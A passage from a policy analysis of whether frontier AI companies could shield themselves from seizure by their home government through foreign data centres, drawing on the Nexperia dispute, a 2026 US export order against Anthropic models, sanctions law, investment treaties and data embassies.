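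The court-appointed officials thus had authority over the headquarters but did not securely control the plant that handled most of the company's shipments. Wingtech could also retaliate through Chinese courts. At its request, a court in Dongguan ordered a freeze on about 2.14 billion yuan of assets and on Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries (Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026)). Nexperia said the order would not affect its daily operations (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*).

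None of this made the Dutch side back down. In November the Amsterdam court placed new restrictions on Wingtech, whose shares had by then fallen more than 70% that year (Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026)). Nexperia officials also planned to look for investors to buy a stake in the company. Wingtech said the officials had proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest of the group, but the officials denied planning to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

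The case supports the idea that a foreign site can outlast a change of control at headquarters, but the Dongguan plant had unusual advantages. It is in China, a very large country with its own chip industry, and the owner it stayed with is also Chinese. By contrast, the operators of an American AI company's data centre in a small allied country could not replace the most advanced AI chips from local factories, and the host government might have no particular loyalty to the company's shareholders.

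### Data centres as hostages

Bostrom's scheme asks investors to trust the home government's promise not to seize the company. *Open Global Investment*, an online explainer about the scheme, includes the objection that even the US government may be unable to make such a promise credible. Bostrom replied that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still expect the United States to honour its financial commitments. But a government can gain much more by seizing an AI company than by defaulting on a bond, so demand for its bonds is weak evidence that investors would trust it not to seize the company.

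Rulers who could not rely on courts to enforce their agreements used to exchange hostages. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Credible Commitments* (1983) that modern businesses do something similar. One party puts something valuable at risk, and its promise becomes easier to believe because it stands to lose that asset if it breaks the promise.

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, set out the idea with a buyer and a supplier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supplier must first spend $10 on equipment that has no other use, then $30 to make the product. The buyer orders before knowing what the product will be worth, which is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $100. If the buyer can cancel freely, the supplier must charge $50 to break even, because the buyer will cancel half the time and the remaining sales have to cover the cost of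 the equipment.

Now suppose the buyer posts a $10 hostage, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. The supplier can still break even at a price of $40. Since cancelling costs $10, the buyer will take delivery whenever the product is worth more than $30, which is exactly when it is worth more than it costs to make. The buyer is better off by an average of $2.

For this result to hold, losing the hostage must hurt the party that made the promise by as much as the other side has at stake. The holder must also receive the hostage's full value, or the holder will not be compensated for a broken promise. But a hostage that the holder values highly is dangerous to hand over, because the holder may invent a breach to keep it. Williamson gives the example of a king who has two daughters and loves them equally. If he only needs to show good faith, he should send the ugly one, because the other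 side will be less tempted to keep her.

Bostrom's suggestion that hosts could seize data centres if the US government broke its promises fits this model imperfectly. The US government makes the promise, but the company owns or rents the data centres. If officials seize only the American sites and leave the parent company to its shareholders, a host that retaliates by seizing the foreign sites mainly hurts the company, which has already lost its American ones, and does the US government little direct harm. The threat works better if the government has taken over the parent company, because the government then owns or uses the foreign sites that a host would seize.

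A host would also need to know when the promise had been broken. A soldier at the gate of a data centre is a clear sign, but most measures available to a government are less obvious. A priority order under the Defense Production Act might be routine procurement or the first step in a gradual takeover. The host could call it a breach if it wanted the chips, or accept the American explanation if it wanted to avoid a quarrel. Williamson noted similar problems in ordinary contracts, where the holder of a hostage can provoke a cancellation or rely on a technicality.

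The company could make its foreign sites less tempting to seize by making them useless without regular updates or cryptographic keys from elsewhere. They would then be like a hostage the captor has little wish to keep. But this would also reduce the hosts' compensation if the home government broke its promise, and their ability to keep the sites running for anyone. The threat works only if a host would still want to carry it out after the seizure at home has happened. If the host would gain only locked machines and a dispute with Washington, it may prefer to do nothing.

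### How much leverage the hosts would have

In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects host countries to gain influence over much more than the fate of one company. Just after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, some Europeans hoped to persuade the company to move, which Leicht thought impossible. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming into service at one American project, while the European Union's public supercomputers had roughly 57,000 AI processors in total. Leicht instead urged American allies to attract a sizeable minority of the developers' computing and business activity.

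Leicht argues that if a coalition of countries took 10% of the world's inference supply offline, prices would jump and users elsewhere would suffer, even if the coalition's own citizens had previously used most of that capacity. Leicht compares such a coalition with the members of OPEC, whose single-digit shares of world oil supply have often helped them resist pressure from superpowers. The capacity must be running frontier models, since few people elsewhere would notice if a government switched off machines running lesser models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also draws the comparison with OPEC and argues that even a single-digit share would probably be enough to inflict real costs. It points out that nobody can stockpile AI capabilities, so countries that lost access would have no reserve.

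A tenth of world capacity would be hard to assemble today. Carnegie estimates that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025 and China had 14%, leaving about 11% for all other countries. A coalition would have needed nearly all of that. The four hosts of the illustrative company would together hold a tenth of world capacity only if the company had a fifth of the world total. They could not easily catch up by spending their own money. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* projects that capital spending by five large American technology companies will exceed $700 billion in 2026, which no coalition of middle powers could approach. Leicht argues that the American developers would pay for much of the building because they are so short of compute.

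The comparison with oil is also imperfect, because oil that an exporter withholds can be sold later, while chips lose value when they stand idle. Companies replace them every three to six years, according to Carnegie, so each idle month uses up roughly 1.4% to 2.8% of a chip's working life. The chips' owner bears that loss, and may be the company that the hosts want to protect. A shortage after a home seizure might worry elected officials, because the home country's citizens and businesses would pay more for AI, but it would also raise the value of every chip still running, including those the home government had just taken.

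Hosts also depend on the companies they host. Carnegie notes that a country with a foreign-owned data centre does not automatically control the models there, and that a model that stops receiving updates will fall behind. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) predicts that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have the leverage, which is nearly the opposite of Leicht's conclusion. Both could be right over different periods. A host can cause an immediate shortage by cutting the power, while the supplier's advantage grows over months as the host's models and chips age.

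Some countries already have stronger means of pressure than hosting a data centre would give them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* mentions threats to withhold components for making semiconductors, which could give other countries influence over a leading AI power. The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, can make such a threat without hosting any frontier data centres. Hosting would make a bigger difference to a country that controls no other essential part of the supply chain.

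### Whether the hosts would protect the company

Even a host with the diplomatic leverage that Brookings describes may not use it to prevent an expropriation. It might instead use its data centre to bargain over tariffs or military aid, and stop supporting the company in return for a concession on either.

A host government could also use the site against the company. Leicht presents this as an attraction of hosting, because the government can shut down the local data centre if a developer breaks a contract to supply the country with its latest models. Leicht accepts that this risk might make a developer hesitate, but argues that wherever a data centre is, a government can switch it off. On this view, the developer is really deciding whether to leave everything with the one government that has just threatened it. The illustrative figures support this only in part, because dispersal limits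 the damage any one host can do but increases the number of governments able to cause damage.

Hosts would also find it hard to act together. If each of the four had an independent 50% chance of shutting its site after a home seizure, there would be about a 6% chance that all four did so and a 31% chance that at least three did. Each host has a reason to let the others act, because the resulting shortage would raise the price that a site still open could charge. Leicht sees a related difficulty in forming the coalition, because every member would have to contribute but only those with data centres would receive the tax revenue and the immediate leverage. Leicht proposes that members share the revenue and the risks, which would require an agreement among governments before the first site opened.

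Fear of retaliation may be the greatest obstacle. Leicht thinks that some of America's closest intelligence and Pacific allies might not risk joining a project that looked hostile to Washington, and suggests starting with Canada and Europe, ideally including Britain. Leicht expects the US government to punish those involved very quickly if it came to see the project as an attempt to take away its AI developers. The proposed solution is to present the foreign sites as investments in American companies, plan them in close contact with the US government, and let it limit technology transfer and decentralisation. This would make the project safer for the hosts but let the home government decide how much leverage they acquired. A government that wanted to keep the option of seizing the company could set the limits tightly enough that the foreign sites would not obstruct a seizure.

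## How the home government's power reaches sites abroad

Finnish police can enter a data centre in Finland, but if an American company runs it, American law also governs much of what happens inside. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) traces this overlap to two principles of international law. The territorial principle lets a state regulate what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Two governments can therefore have valid claims on the same building. Which government prevails depends on its power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the two states.

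The host government has police near the site, but the home government can often stop the site from operating without sending anyone there, because it has the company's directors, bank accounts and most of its engineers within reach.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend all access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two models had the same underlying capabilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was for general use, while only selected organisations could use Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)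 reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

Anthropic cut off every user, including Americans. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It announced the shutdown the same day. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

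The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. In its first statement, Anthropic said that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic obeyed, though it thought that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases.

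The Commerce Department did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. This law lets the department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Chip exporters often receive such letters about particular Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreigner in the world and models that had not been under any export control.

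Foreign governments noticed how little warning the order gave. Two days after it, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models, and that having only one option was never a good idea. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* also reported that the research firm Gartner called it the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and expected more cases. The European Union had launched a programme to reduce its dependence on foreign technology earlier that month, so the order strengthened an existing policy. Leicht told Axios that Chinese models might become an attractive backup for some uses, but that no country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider.

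The government relaxed the order in stages. In late June it let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Anthropic had promised to let federal authorities test new models before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of attempts to bypass safeguards. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

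Foreign data centres would not have helped, because the order applied to people's access to the models, wherever the chips were. A site in Canada would have had to stop running Fable along with every other site. It could have kept running older models, so the company would have kept its foreign capacity but lost the most valuable use for it. Such an order also complicates staffing, because a site is more independent of Washington if local people run it, but they would not be allowed access to the newest model.

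### Six channels

The June order used export controls. The table compares them with the other ways the US government can affect a foreign site. None of these needs a new act of Congress if an existing statute covers the particular order.

| Channel | How fast it works | What happens at the foreign site |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to the parent company and its executives | Hours | The company itself changes or stops the work |
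| Demands for data | Days to weeks | The government gets a copy, and the site keeps running |
| Export controls on weights and software | Hours to days | The site loses the newest models and updates |
| Export controls on chips and pressure on their suppliers | At once for deliveries, years for installed chips | The site shrinks and falls behind |
| Asset freezes | Hours to days | Banks, suppliers and customers stop dealing with the company |
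| Orders to American cloud companies | Hours | The operator of the site stops the service |

### Orders to the company and its executives

A foreign data centre usually belongs to, or is run for, a local subsidiary of the American company. The subsidiary's directors have duties under local law and may refuse an instruction if following it would break that law. But the parent, as shareholder, can normally replace them. It also controls the accounts through which engineers manage the machines, and can often shut down a distant cluster as easily as a nearby one.

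The government therefore gives its order to the parent company. Executives who live in the United States can face fines or prison if they disobey. They could move abroad in advance, but so many of a developer's senior staff work near its headquarters that their departure would alert the government.

After a full seizure the government would not even need to issue an order, because it would be running the head office.

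### Data held abroad

In 2013 US federal prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails, stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court ruled that the warrant did not cover data stored there. Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court ruled on the case. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data that they control, wherever they store it. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order, and the provider can object in court.

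If an AI company rents a foreign site from Amazon, prosecutors could in principle ask Amazon for files that the company keeps there, including model weights. This would be a clumsy way to take over the company, because the Act serves criminal investigations, and a search warrant requires probable cause to believe that the files contain evidence of a crime. The Act also doesn't require a provider to decrypt files, so if only the AI company holds the keys, Amazon might have nothing readable to hand over.

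Such demands are more useful for finding out what a site is doing. A cloud provider has records of who rented which chips, for how long, and where they logged in from. A government considering stronger measures could use these records to learn whether a company was quietly moving its training work abroad.

### Export controls on chips, software and weights

American export rules can apply to an object long after it has left the country. They can also cover a chip made in Taiwan if its makers used American software or equipment. The United States used such rules to cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that the government could pressure chip manufacturers in the same way. A manufacturer that kept supplying a blacklisted AI company would risk losing the American tools it needs to make chips for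 all its other customers.

Stopping deliveries would not stop chips already running. Suppose 5% of a site's chips fail each year and the operators cannot replace them. After three years, about 86% would still work. If the rest of the industry doubled its capacity every year over the same period, the site's share of the total would fall to roughly a ninth of what it had been. The site would remain useful for running existing models but would soon be too small to compete in training new ones. Large sites also need network switches, cooling parts and software fixes, and a shortage of any of these might stop a cluster before chip failures did.

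Controls on weights work much faster. If researchers in California produce a new model, the government can require a licence to send its weights to a site abroad. If the licence were refused, the site would be left with the last version it had received. The Commerce Department needed only a letter to impose export restrictions on model weights in its June order, which answered an objection from one reader of the Redwood essay that weights were not under such restrictions.

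### Emergency powers and banks

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. Redwood Research notes that officials have interpreted this condition broadly. Congress doesn't have to approve the order. It can pass a resolution to end the emergency, but the president can veto it.

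The Act could apply even to an American company if it builds abroad, because it would have foreign landlords, power suppliers and employees, and almost every payment to a foreign site would involve a foreign interest. Bostrom's plan to sell shares to investors all over the world would create more such interests. Those shareholders are meant to make expropriation politically harder, but their holdings could also give a president a legal basis for an emergency order.

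A freeze would spread quickly through the banking system. According to Redwood Research, any international bank that wants to do business in the United States would have to avoid the company, and that includes essentially every major bank in the world. A foreign site might have electricity, chips and willing staff but no ordinary way to pay for them. The host government could open an account for the site at the central bank or a state bank, but the host would then be paying the site's bills.

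The Supreme Court's decision in early 2026 against President Trump's emergency tariffs only partly limits these powers. Redwood Research argues that tariffs are taxes, whereas an order blocking a company's departure would be an outright restriction, which is closer to what the Act was written for. A company might do better to claim that its model weights fall within the Act's exemption for "informational materials", which helped TikTok persuade federal judges to block orders against it in 2020. Even if the company won, its foreign sites might run out of money first.

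### American cloud companies as operators

If an American developer rents its foreign sites from an American hyperscaler, the US government can order either company to act on those sites.

Richardson and colleagues measured how common this arrangement is. They used public information to record the nationality of the companies that operated, or provided cloud services for, 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, American companies' share by value was 56% and domestic companies' share was 19%. The researchers could not identify an operator for another 25%, so the true American share may be higher.

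The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest AI projects, and investment is only a rough measure of computing capacity. The general pattern still matters to a company that wants to spread its risk, because if it rents from Amazon in four countries, it has four host governments but one operator under American law. Its sites are then much closer to the "all together" case than to the "independent" case in the previous section's example.

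### Limits on building abroad

The American government can also limit how much capacity a company has abroad. In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule on the worldwide distribution of AI chips. An American company that wanted a general authorisation to build data centres abroad would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could have placed at most a quarter outside a group of close allies, and at most 7% in any one country outside that group.

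The illustrative company, with half of its capacity at home and an eighth in each of four hosts, would just have met the first condition. But an eighth is more than the 7% limit for other countries, so all four hosts would have had to be close allies, a group that did not include the Gulf states. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

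The administration's attitude to foreign sites changed during 2026. In early September Google announced a $15 billion investment in AI infrastructure in Finland, its largest single investment in Europe (Hale (2026), *Google to invest $15 billion in AI infrastructure in Finland*). On 14 September Trump wrote on social media that he was unhappy with the plan and wanted Google to reconsider. He said the company had gone to Finland because it found American permits too hard to get (ServerNews (2026), *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии*). The Finnish prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said the next day that he was not very worried (Suopanki (2026), *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*). At the end of the month Finland's president was still publicly explaining why Google had chosen his country (Curto (2026), *Google bets $15B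 on Finland as nation's president explains why*).

Trump went much further at a press conference on 20 November. He said the government would not allow companies to build data centres in other countries, then that they could but would pay "a tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he mentioned a proposed site in Finland as one that would not go ahead. His stated reason was that China would otherwise "take all of them". He gave no rate or starting date for the tax and said he had not yet told his officials.

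Only Congress can levy a federal tax, and Trump did not say whether he would ask it to tax US companies that build data centres overseas, according to Bragg's *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (2026). The Democrats had just won control of Congress in the midterm elections (ABC News, *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers*, 2026). Bringing the sites home would also be difficult, because voters had supported restrictions on data centres in 52 of the 53 ballot measures Bragg counted. The tax was still only a proposal on 22 November, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026), and no bill or order to put it into effect had surfaced by then.

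A president could stop foreign sites without a tax by having the Commerce Department refuse licences for the chips, which is faster and doesn't require a vote. A complete ban would hurt American companies, though. They have commercial reasons to build near users, and according to Bragg's report they also need foreign sites for reliability and to comply with laws that require them to process some data locally.

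### Chinese companies

A Chinese developer would face similar obstacles if it tried to put its assets out of Beijing's reach. China keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export without a licence. In August 2020 it added several AI technologies, including algorithms that recommend content to users. This gave the Chinese government a say in any sale of TikTok, because the Chinese parent company needed a licence to transfer the app's recommendation system to an American buyer. The controls cover know-how as well as goods, so a Chinese company may need permission to share restricted methods with its own foreign subsidiary.

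Richardson and colleagues write that China, like the United States, requires its companies to comply with official demands for data wherever they store it. Chinese companies had less foreign capacity to protect. They operated about 5% of the projects in the dataset by value, although that figure is probably too low because public information is poor.

### Could a frontier developer leave?

If foreign sites remain under American power as long as an American company runs them, the company could try to stop being American. Redwood Research argues in an essay that the government could easily prevent this and probably would. Readers who replied to the essay challenged most of the argument's five premises.

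The first premise is that a company that really leaves must move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. If it left any of these behind, it would still depend on people Washington could command. One reader replied that a company could move just its headquarters to Europe and keep renting American data centres. That would change the company's nationality but leave its most important supplier under American law. Leicht expects that the government could restrict both the export of American chips and a foreign company's remote access to them.

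The second premise, that the government would notice, is probably the hardest to dispute. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate their move and very large transfers of money. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would need millions.

The third premise is that the government would not need a vote in Congress to stop a company from moving abroad. Export controls would block the chips, and emergency orders would block payments and the transfer of intellectual property. Redwood Research adds that this makes it much easier to keep a company in the country than to nationalise it. The essay therefore expects export controls to block moves abroad some time before any nationalisation, if either happens. A company that waits to build abroad until it fears seizure will probably be too late.

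Fourth, a company that abandoned its American assets would lose its place at the frontier. Some readers thought this argument underrated the staff. The French developer Mistral came largely from people who had worked at Meta and Google DeepMind, and nobody stopped them from leaving. The author agreed that individuals could leave, but doubted that they could catch up without the chips, money and unpublished methods. Another reader argued that over two years or more, the location of today's hardware matters less than where the next generation goes. Most advanced chips are made outside the United States, so this reader thought Washington had less control than it seems to. But the chip manufacturers use American tools and designs, which would take far longer than two years to replace.

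The last premise is that officials would want to stop the company. Redwood Research compares the likely reaction to the uproar if the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announced a move to Canada. Readers responded that the administration has allowed chip sales to China and encouraged data centres in the Middle East, which suggests a more relaxed attitude. Redwood Research accepted this as weak evidence, but replied that chip sales bring profits and jobs to American companies and can be stopped later, whereas a developer that has left is very hard to bring back. The June order suggests that a permissive government can change course quickly, since the same administration had announced the end of the Biden chip rule about a year earlier.

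Leicht also thinks a sudden move is impossible, mostly for practical reasons. The EU's proposed computing "gigafactories", for example, were unlikely to operate before 2028. A company would also have to give up the American capital markets just when it needed them most. Leicht thinks even a public invitation would do harm, because Anthropic would have to reject it visibly to avoid retaliation.

But Leicht believes the foreign share could grow gradually. Allied governments could offer long contracts, faster permits, lower taxes and investment from pension funds. They would also have to let developers train models under copyright rules at least as permissive as America's. Otherwise a company might put large data centres abroad but keep its important work, and the resulting knowledge, in the United States.

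Redwood Research expects even gradual moves to provoke a substantial backlash. Trump's reaction to the Finnish site supports this view, since Google was not trying to leave and had announced only one investment. The support for Gulf data centres in 2025 is evidence against it. A dispersal plan takes many years, so a company will probably face both support and hostility. Bostrom's suggestion partly avoids the relocation argument because it requires a company only to hold some assets abroad, not to leave. But it would be difficult to make those assets independent enough to be useful after a seizure.

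### When a foreign site would keep working

The nearest precedent for a host government ordering an American subsidiary to defy Washington is from 1982, when the Reagan administration forbade the foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The French government ordered Dresser France, a Texas company's subsidiary, to deliver the compressors it had built, and Dresser France did so. The administration responded by cutting it off from American goods and technology, then lifted the pipeline sanctions that November after negotiations with allied governments.

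France could win this contest because the compressors were already finished. A data centre has to go on working every day, and the operators would need several things that an American company doesn't normally leave in local hands:

- A local owner would have to control the building and the chips, so that the parent company could not simply close the site or dismiss its managers.
- Local staff would have to know how to run both the cluster and the model without help from headquarters, and be willing to ignore its instructions.
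- The site would need spare parts and a copy of all essential software, because American suppliers would stop helping.
- The weights and the keys that unlock them would have to be in the country, under the control of people whom Washington could not compel.
- The host government would have to order the site to continue, protect its staff and find a way to pay its bills despite American sanctions.

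Each additional requirement raises the risk of failure. If each of the five had a 70% chance of being met, independently of the others, all five would be met only about 17% of the time. That is close to the 20% survival rate assumed for each of the illustrative company's sites, and 70% may be too high for an ordinary commercial site today.

The host's willingness is especially uncertain. Redwood Research notes that the United States used the threat of sanctions to make European companies stop trading with Iran, even though their governments wanted the trade to continue. A host might tolerate such pressure for a few weeks to gain a bargaining position. To hold out for a year, it would need very strong reasons to want the site running or a way to hurt the United States in return.

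How long the site must run independently depends on its purpose. A few weeks might be enough to keep hospitals and businesses supplied while the company's owners sought a court order, and a stock of parts and a locally held key would help a great deal with that. Competing with the seized company for several years would require new chips, new models and a bank, all of which the home government can obstruct.

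A company could arrange every item on the list in advance, but only by giving up much of its own control. Local owners and staff who can refuse orders from a seized headquarters can also refuse them before any seizure, and the host government may be able to obtain a key that Washington cannot.

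## What protects a foreign site from the host government

A site that keeps running against Washington's wishes depends on its host for electricity, police protection and perhaps even a bank account. *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), by the economist Raymond Vernon, describes the danger of this dependence in a model known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a company builds, several countries compete for its investment, so it can ask for low taxes and quick permits. Once it has built a mine or a refinery, it cannot move the plant, so the host can raise taxes, add conditions or seize it.

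*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains why the host's bargaining position tends to improve with time. If the project earns far more than anyone expected, officials see large profits leaving the country and become less satisfied with the original deal. Local firms also learn the business and may become able to run the plant themselves.

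The model worked well for the mines and oilfields that developing countries nationalised in the early 1970s, but much less well for factories. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987), Stephen Kobrin tested it on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Bargaining power still explained the results, but the manufacturers did not inherently lose it over time. They kept it best in high-technology industries, where the host wanted a steady supply of new products and methods. In the Mexican car industry, according to another study that Eden and colleagues cite, the government was strongest before the foreign companies arrived, because the companies wanted access to the Mexican market.

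### How far the model fits a data centre

The building, grid connection and power contract of a data centre are as immovable as a mine, but workers can unbolt the chips, which make up most of the cost, and fly them out if customs officers allow it. Chips also lose value quickly, unlike copper in the ground. If their value falls evenly to zero over five years, a host that seizes a site three years after it opens gets chips worth 40% of what they cost. After five years, the chips would be worth almost nothing.

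Because the host depends on outsiders for new chips and models, it must renegotiate part of its bargain with the company whenever the hardware needs replacing. A company can also use movable assets as leverage. In the 1980s, foreign oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program by moving drilling rigs abroad, cancelling new investments and enlisting the US government, according to research cited by Eden and colleagues. Manufacturers also spread their plants across several countries so that no single host can hold them hostage, which is Bostrom's idea applied to a different government.

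But this protection would largely disappear after a seizure at home. The company might have no new chips or models to offer, and the US government would hardly intervene for owners it had just dispossessed. The host would gain little by waiting and would have good reason to use the chips while they still worked. In a war or a close technological race, it might also need them so urgently that officials would not care that they would be obsolete in three years.

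In ordinary times, a host government is more likely to extract more value from a site than to seize it. It can raise the price of electricity or reserve some of the compute for its own ministries, and the company may still find it worthwhile to buy the next generation of chips.

### Data embassies

A host government can promise in law not to enter a site. Estonia feared that an invasion or cyberattack could destroy its public records, so it keeps copies of important government databases on its own servers in a Luxembourg data centre. Under a 2017 agreement, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent, and the equipment and data are immune from search, requisition and seizure by creditors. People call the site a data embassy, though it is not a diplomatic mission and needed its own treaty. The immunity belongs to the Estonian state and would not cover a private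 company's servers in the same data centre.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a framework for more such arrangements, covering their legal basis, data handling, technical safeguards and daily operations. The framework has no legal force and is meant to help governments negotiate with each other. It treats companies mainly as suppliers, operators and investors, so a frontier developer that wanted immunity would still need a state to obtain it on its behalf.

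Legislation in the Gulf comes closer to covering companies. Bahrain has a law that lets foreign states apply their own laws to designated cloud environments, and the Forum gives the example of data in Bahrain that remains under Swiss law. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would create three kinds of site:

- A private hub would operate exclusively under the law of a guest country.
- In an extended hub, an operator or its customers could run their work under a guest country's law.
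- A virtual hub would be a shared environment in which foreign work remained under a foreign state's legal authority.

An AI company could plausibly use an extended or virtual hub, which would need a regulator's approval or an agreement between the two governments, depending on the type. The law was still a draft when the Forum described it in May 2026. A state that grants special status in its own legislation can also repeal that legislation later.

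Such a status could defeat the purpose of dispersal for an American developer. If American law governed the site, the host would have agreed to stay out, and the US government would have a clearer claim to give orders there. The company would do better under the law of a third country, perhaps with a Swiss operator, but that country would have to agree to its law governing the site.

A data embassy is better suited to storage than to computing. Estonia achieves its aim if one copy of its records survives, and a similar site could protect a copy of the model weights. But a large cluster of chips needs power, cooling and technicians every day, and the host could stop it by cutting the electricity without entering the building.

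### Who can bring a treaty claim

If the host seizes a site, the company will want to claim compensation outside the host's own courts. More than 2,000 investment treaties are in force, and in a typical one, two states promise to protect each other's investors and let them bring claims before an international tribunal. The claimant must be a national or company of one state with an investment in the other. Shares, buildings, intellectual property and many contract rights count as investments, so the owner of a data centre and the AI company that rents it might each have a claim for its own losses.

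These treaties generally protect only foreigners. An American company has no treaty claim against the United States if the government takes its property. Its foreign shareholders may have one, depending on their nationality. GIC, a Singaporean state fund that has invested in Anthropic, could in principle bring a claim under the trade agreement between the United States and Singapore. Two of OpenAI's investors, SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi, have no comparable treaty under which to bring claims in their own names.

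Shareholders' protection also depends on what the state seizes. The US government has long argued that minority shareholders can claim if a state takes their shares, but not if it takes the company's property and their shares only lose value as a result. The Fifth Amendment, on which Bostrom relies, is probably the stronger protection for most foreign shareholders.

An American company that builds abroad needs a treaty between the United States and the host country that lets it sue the host government. Many of the most likely host countries have no such treaty.

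| Possible host | Can an American company bring its own treaty claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | No | No investment treaty with the United States |
| Bahrain | Yes | Investment treaty in force since 2001 |
| Britain, Finland, Norway | No | No modern investment treaty with the United States |
| Canada | No | The old North American agreement's protection for earlier investments ended in 2023 |
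| Japan | No | A 1953 treaty leaves claims to the governments |
| Australia | No | The trade agreement has no general right for investors to start arbitration |
| Singapore, South Korea | Yes | Trade agreements that include investor arbitration |
| Poland, Estonia | Yes | Investment treaties from the 1990s |

Older US commerce treaties, such as those with Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, require compensation for seized property. But only the US government can take a dispute under them to the International Court of Justice. If the US government had itself seized the company, the former owners would have to ask that same government to bring the case.

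A company can fill some of these gaps by owning the site through a subsidiary in a third country. Britain has had an investment treaty with the United Arab Emirates since the 1990s, so a British subsidiary that owned a site in Abu Dhabi might be able to bring a claim under it. The Russian businessmen who controlled the oil company Yukos held their shares this way, through companies in Cyprus and the Isle of Man (*Hulley v Russia*, 2026), and a tribunal accepted those companies as foreign investors.

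Routing ownership this way does little for a site in Finland if the holding company is Dutch, because the European Union's highest court ruled in 2018 that investor arbitration under a treaty between member states conflicts with EU law. Many other treaties let a host government refuse protection to a holding company with no real business in the country where it is registered.

The company must also reorganise before a dispute is foreseeable. The tobacco company Philip Morris placed its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary when a dispute over plain cigarette packaging was already foreseeable, and in 2015 a tribunal dismissed its claim as an abuse of process. Even a holding company set up in time has the drawback of giving one more government authority over the site's owner.

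### What counts as expropriation

An investor can easily prove an open seizure. For indirect expropriation, tribunals ask whether the investor has suffered a "substantial deprivation", for example because officials replaced its managers or took over daily operations. Treaties usually permit both direct and indirect expropriation if the state acts for a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows due process and pays the market value. Most also require "fair and equitable treatment", so an investor may have a claim over arbitrary conduct that falls short of expropriation.

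The Nexperia dispute shows how quickly an investor can lose control without a formal expropriation. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked for the first time a 1952 law on the availability of goods in emergencies. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, his order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says he acted because the chief executive had improperly transferred money, technology and other assets to a foreign entity.

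The next day, members of Nexperia's board petitioned the Enterprise Chamber, a court in Amsterdam that handles disputes within companies. By the middle of October, the court had suspended the chief executive, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. The minister suspended his order on 19 November, after China had begun to ease its restrictions on exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, but he could not lift the court's separate measures.

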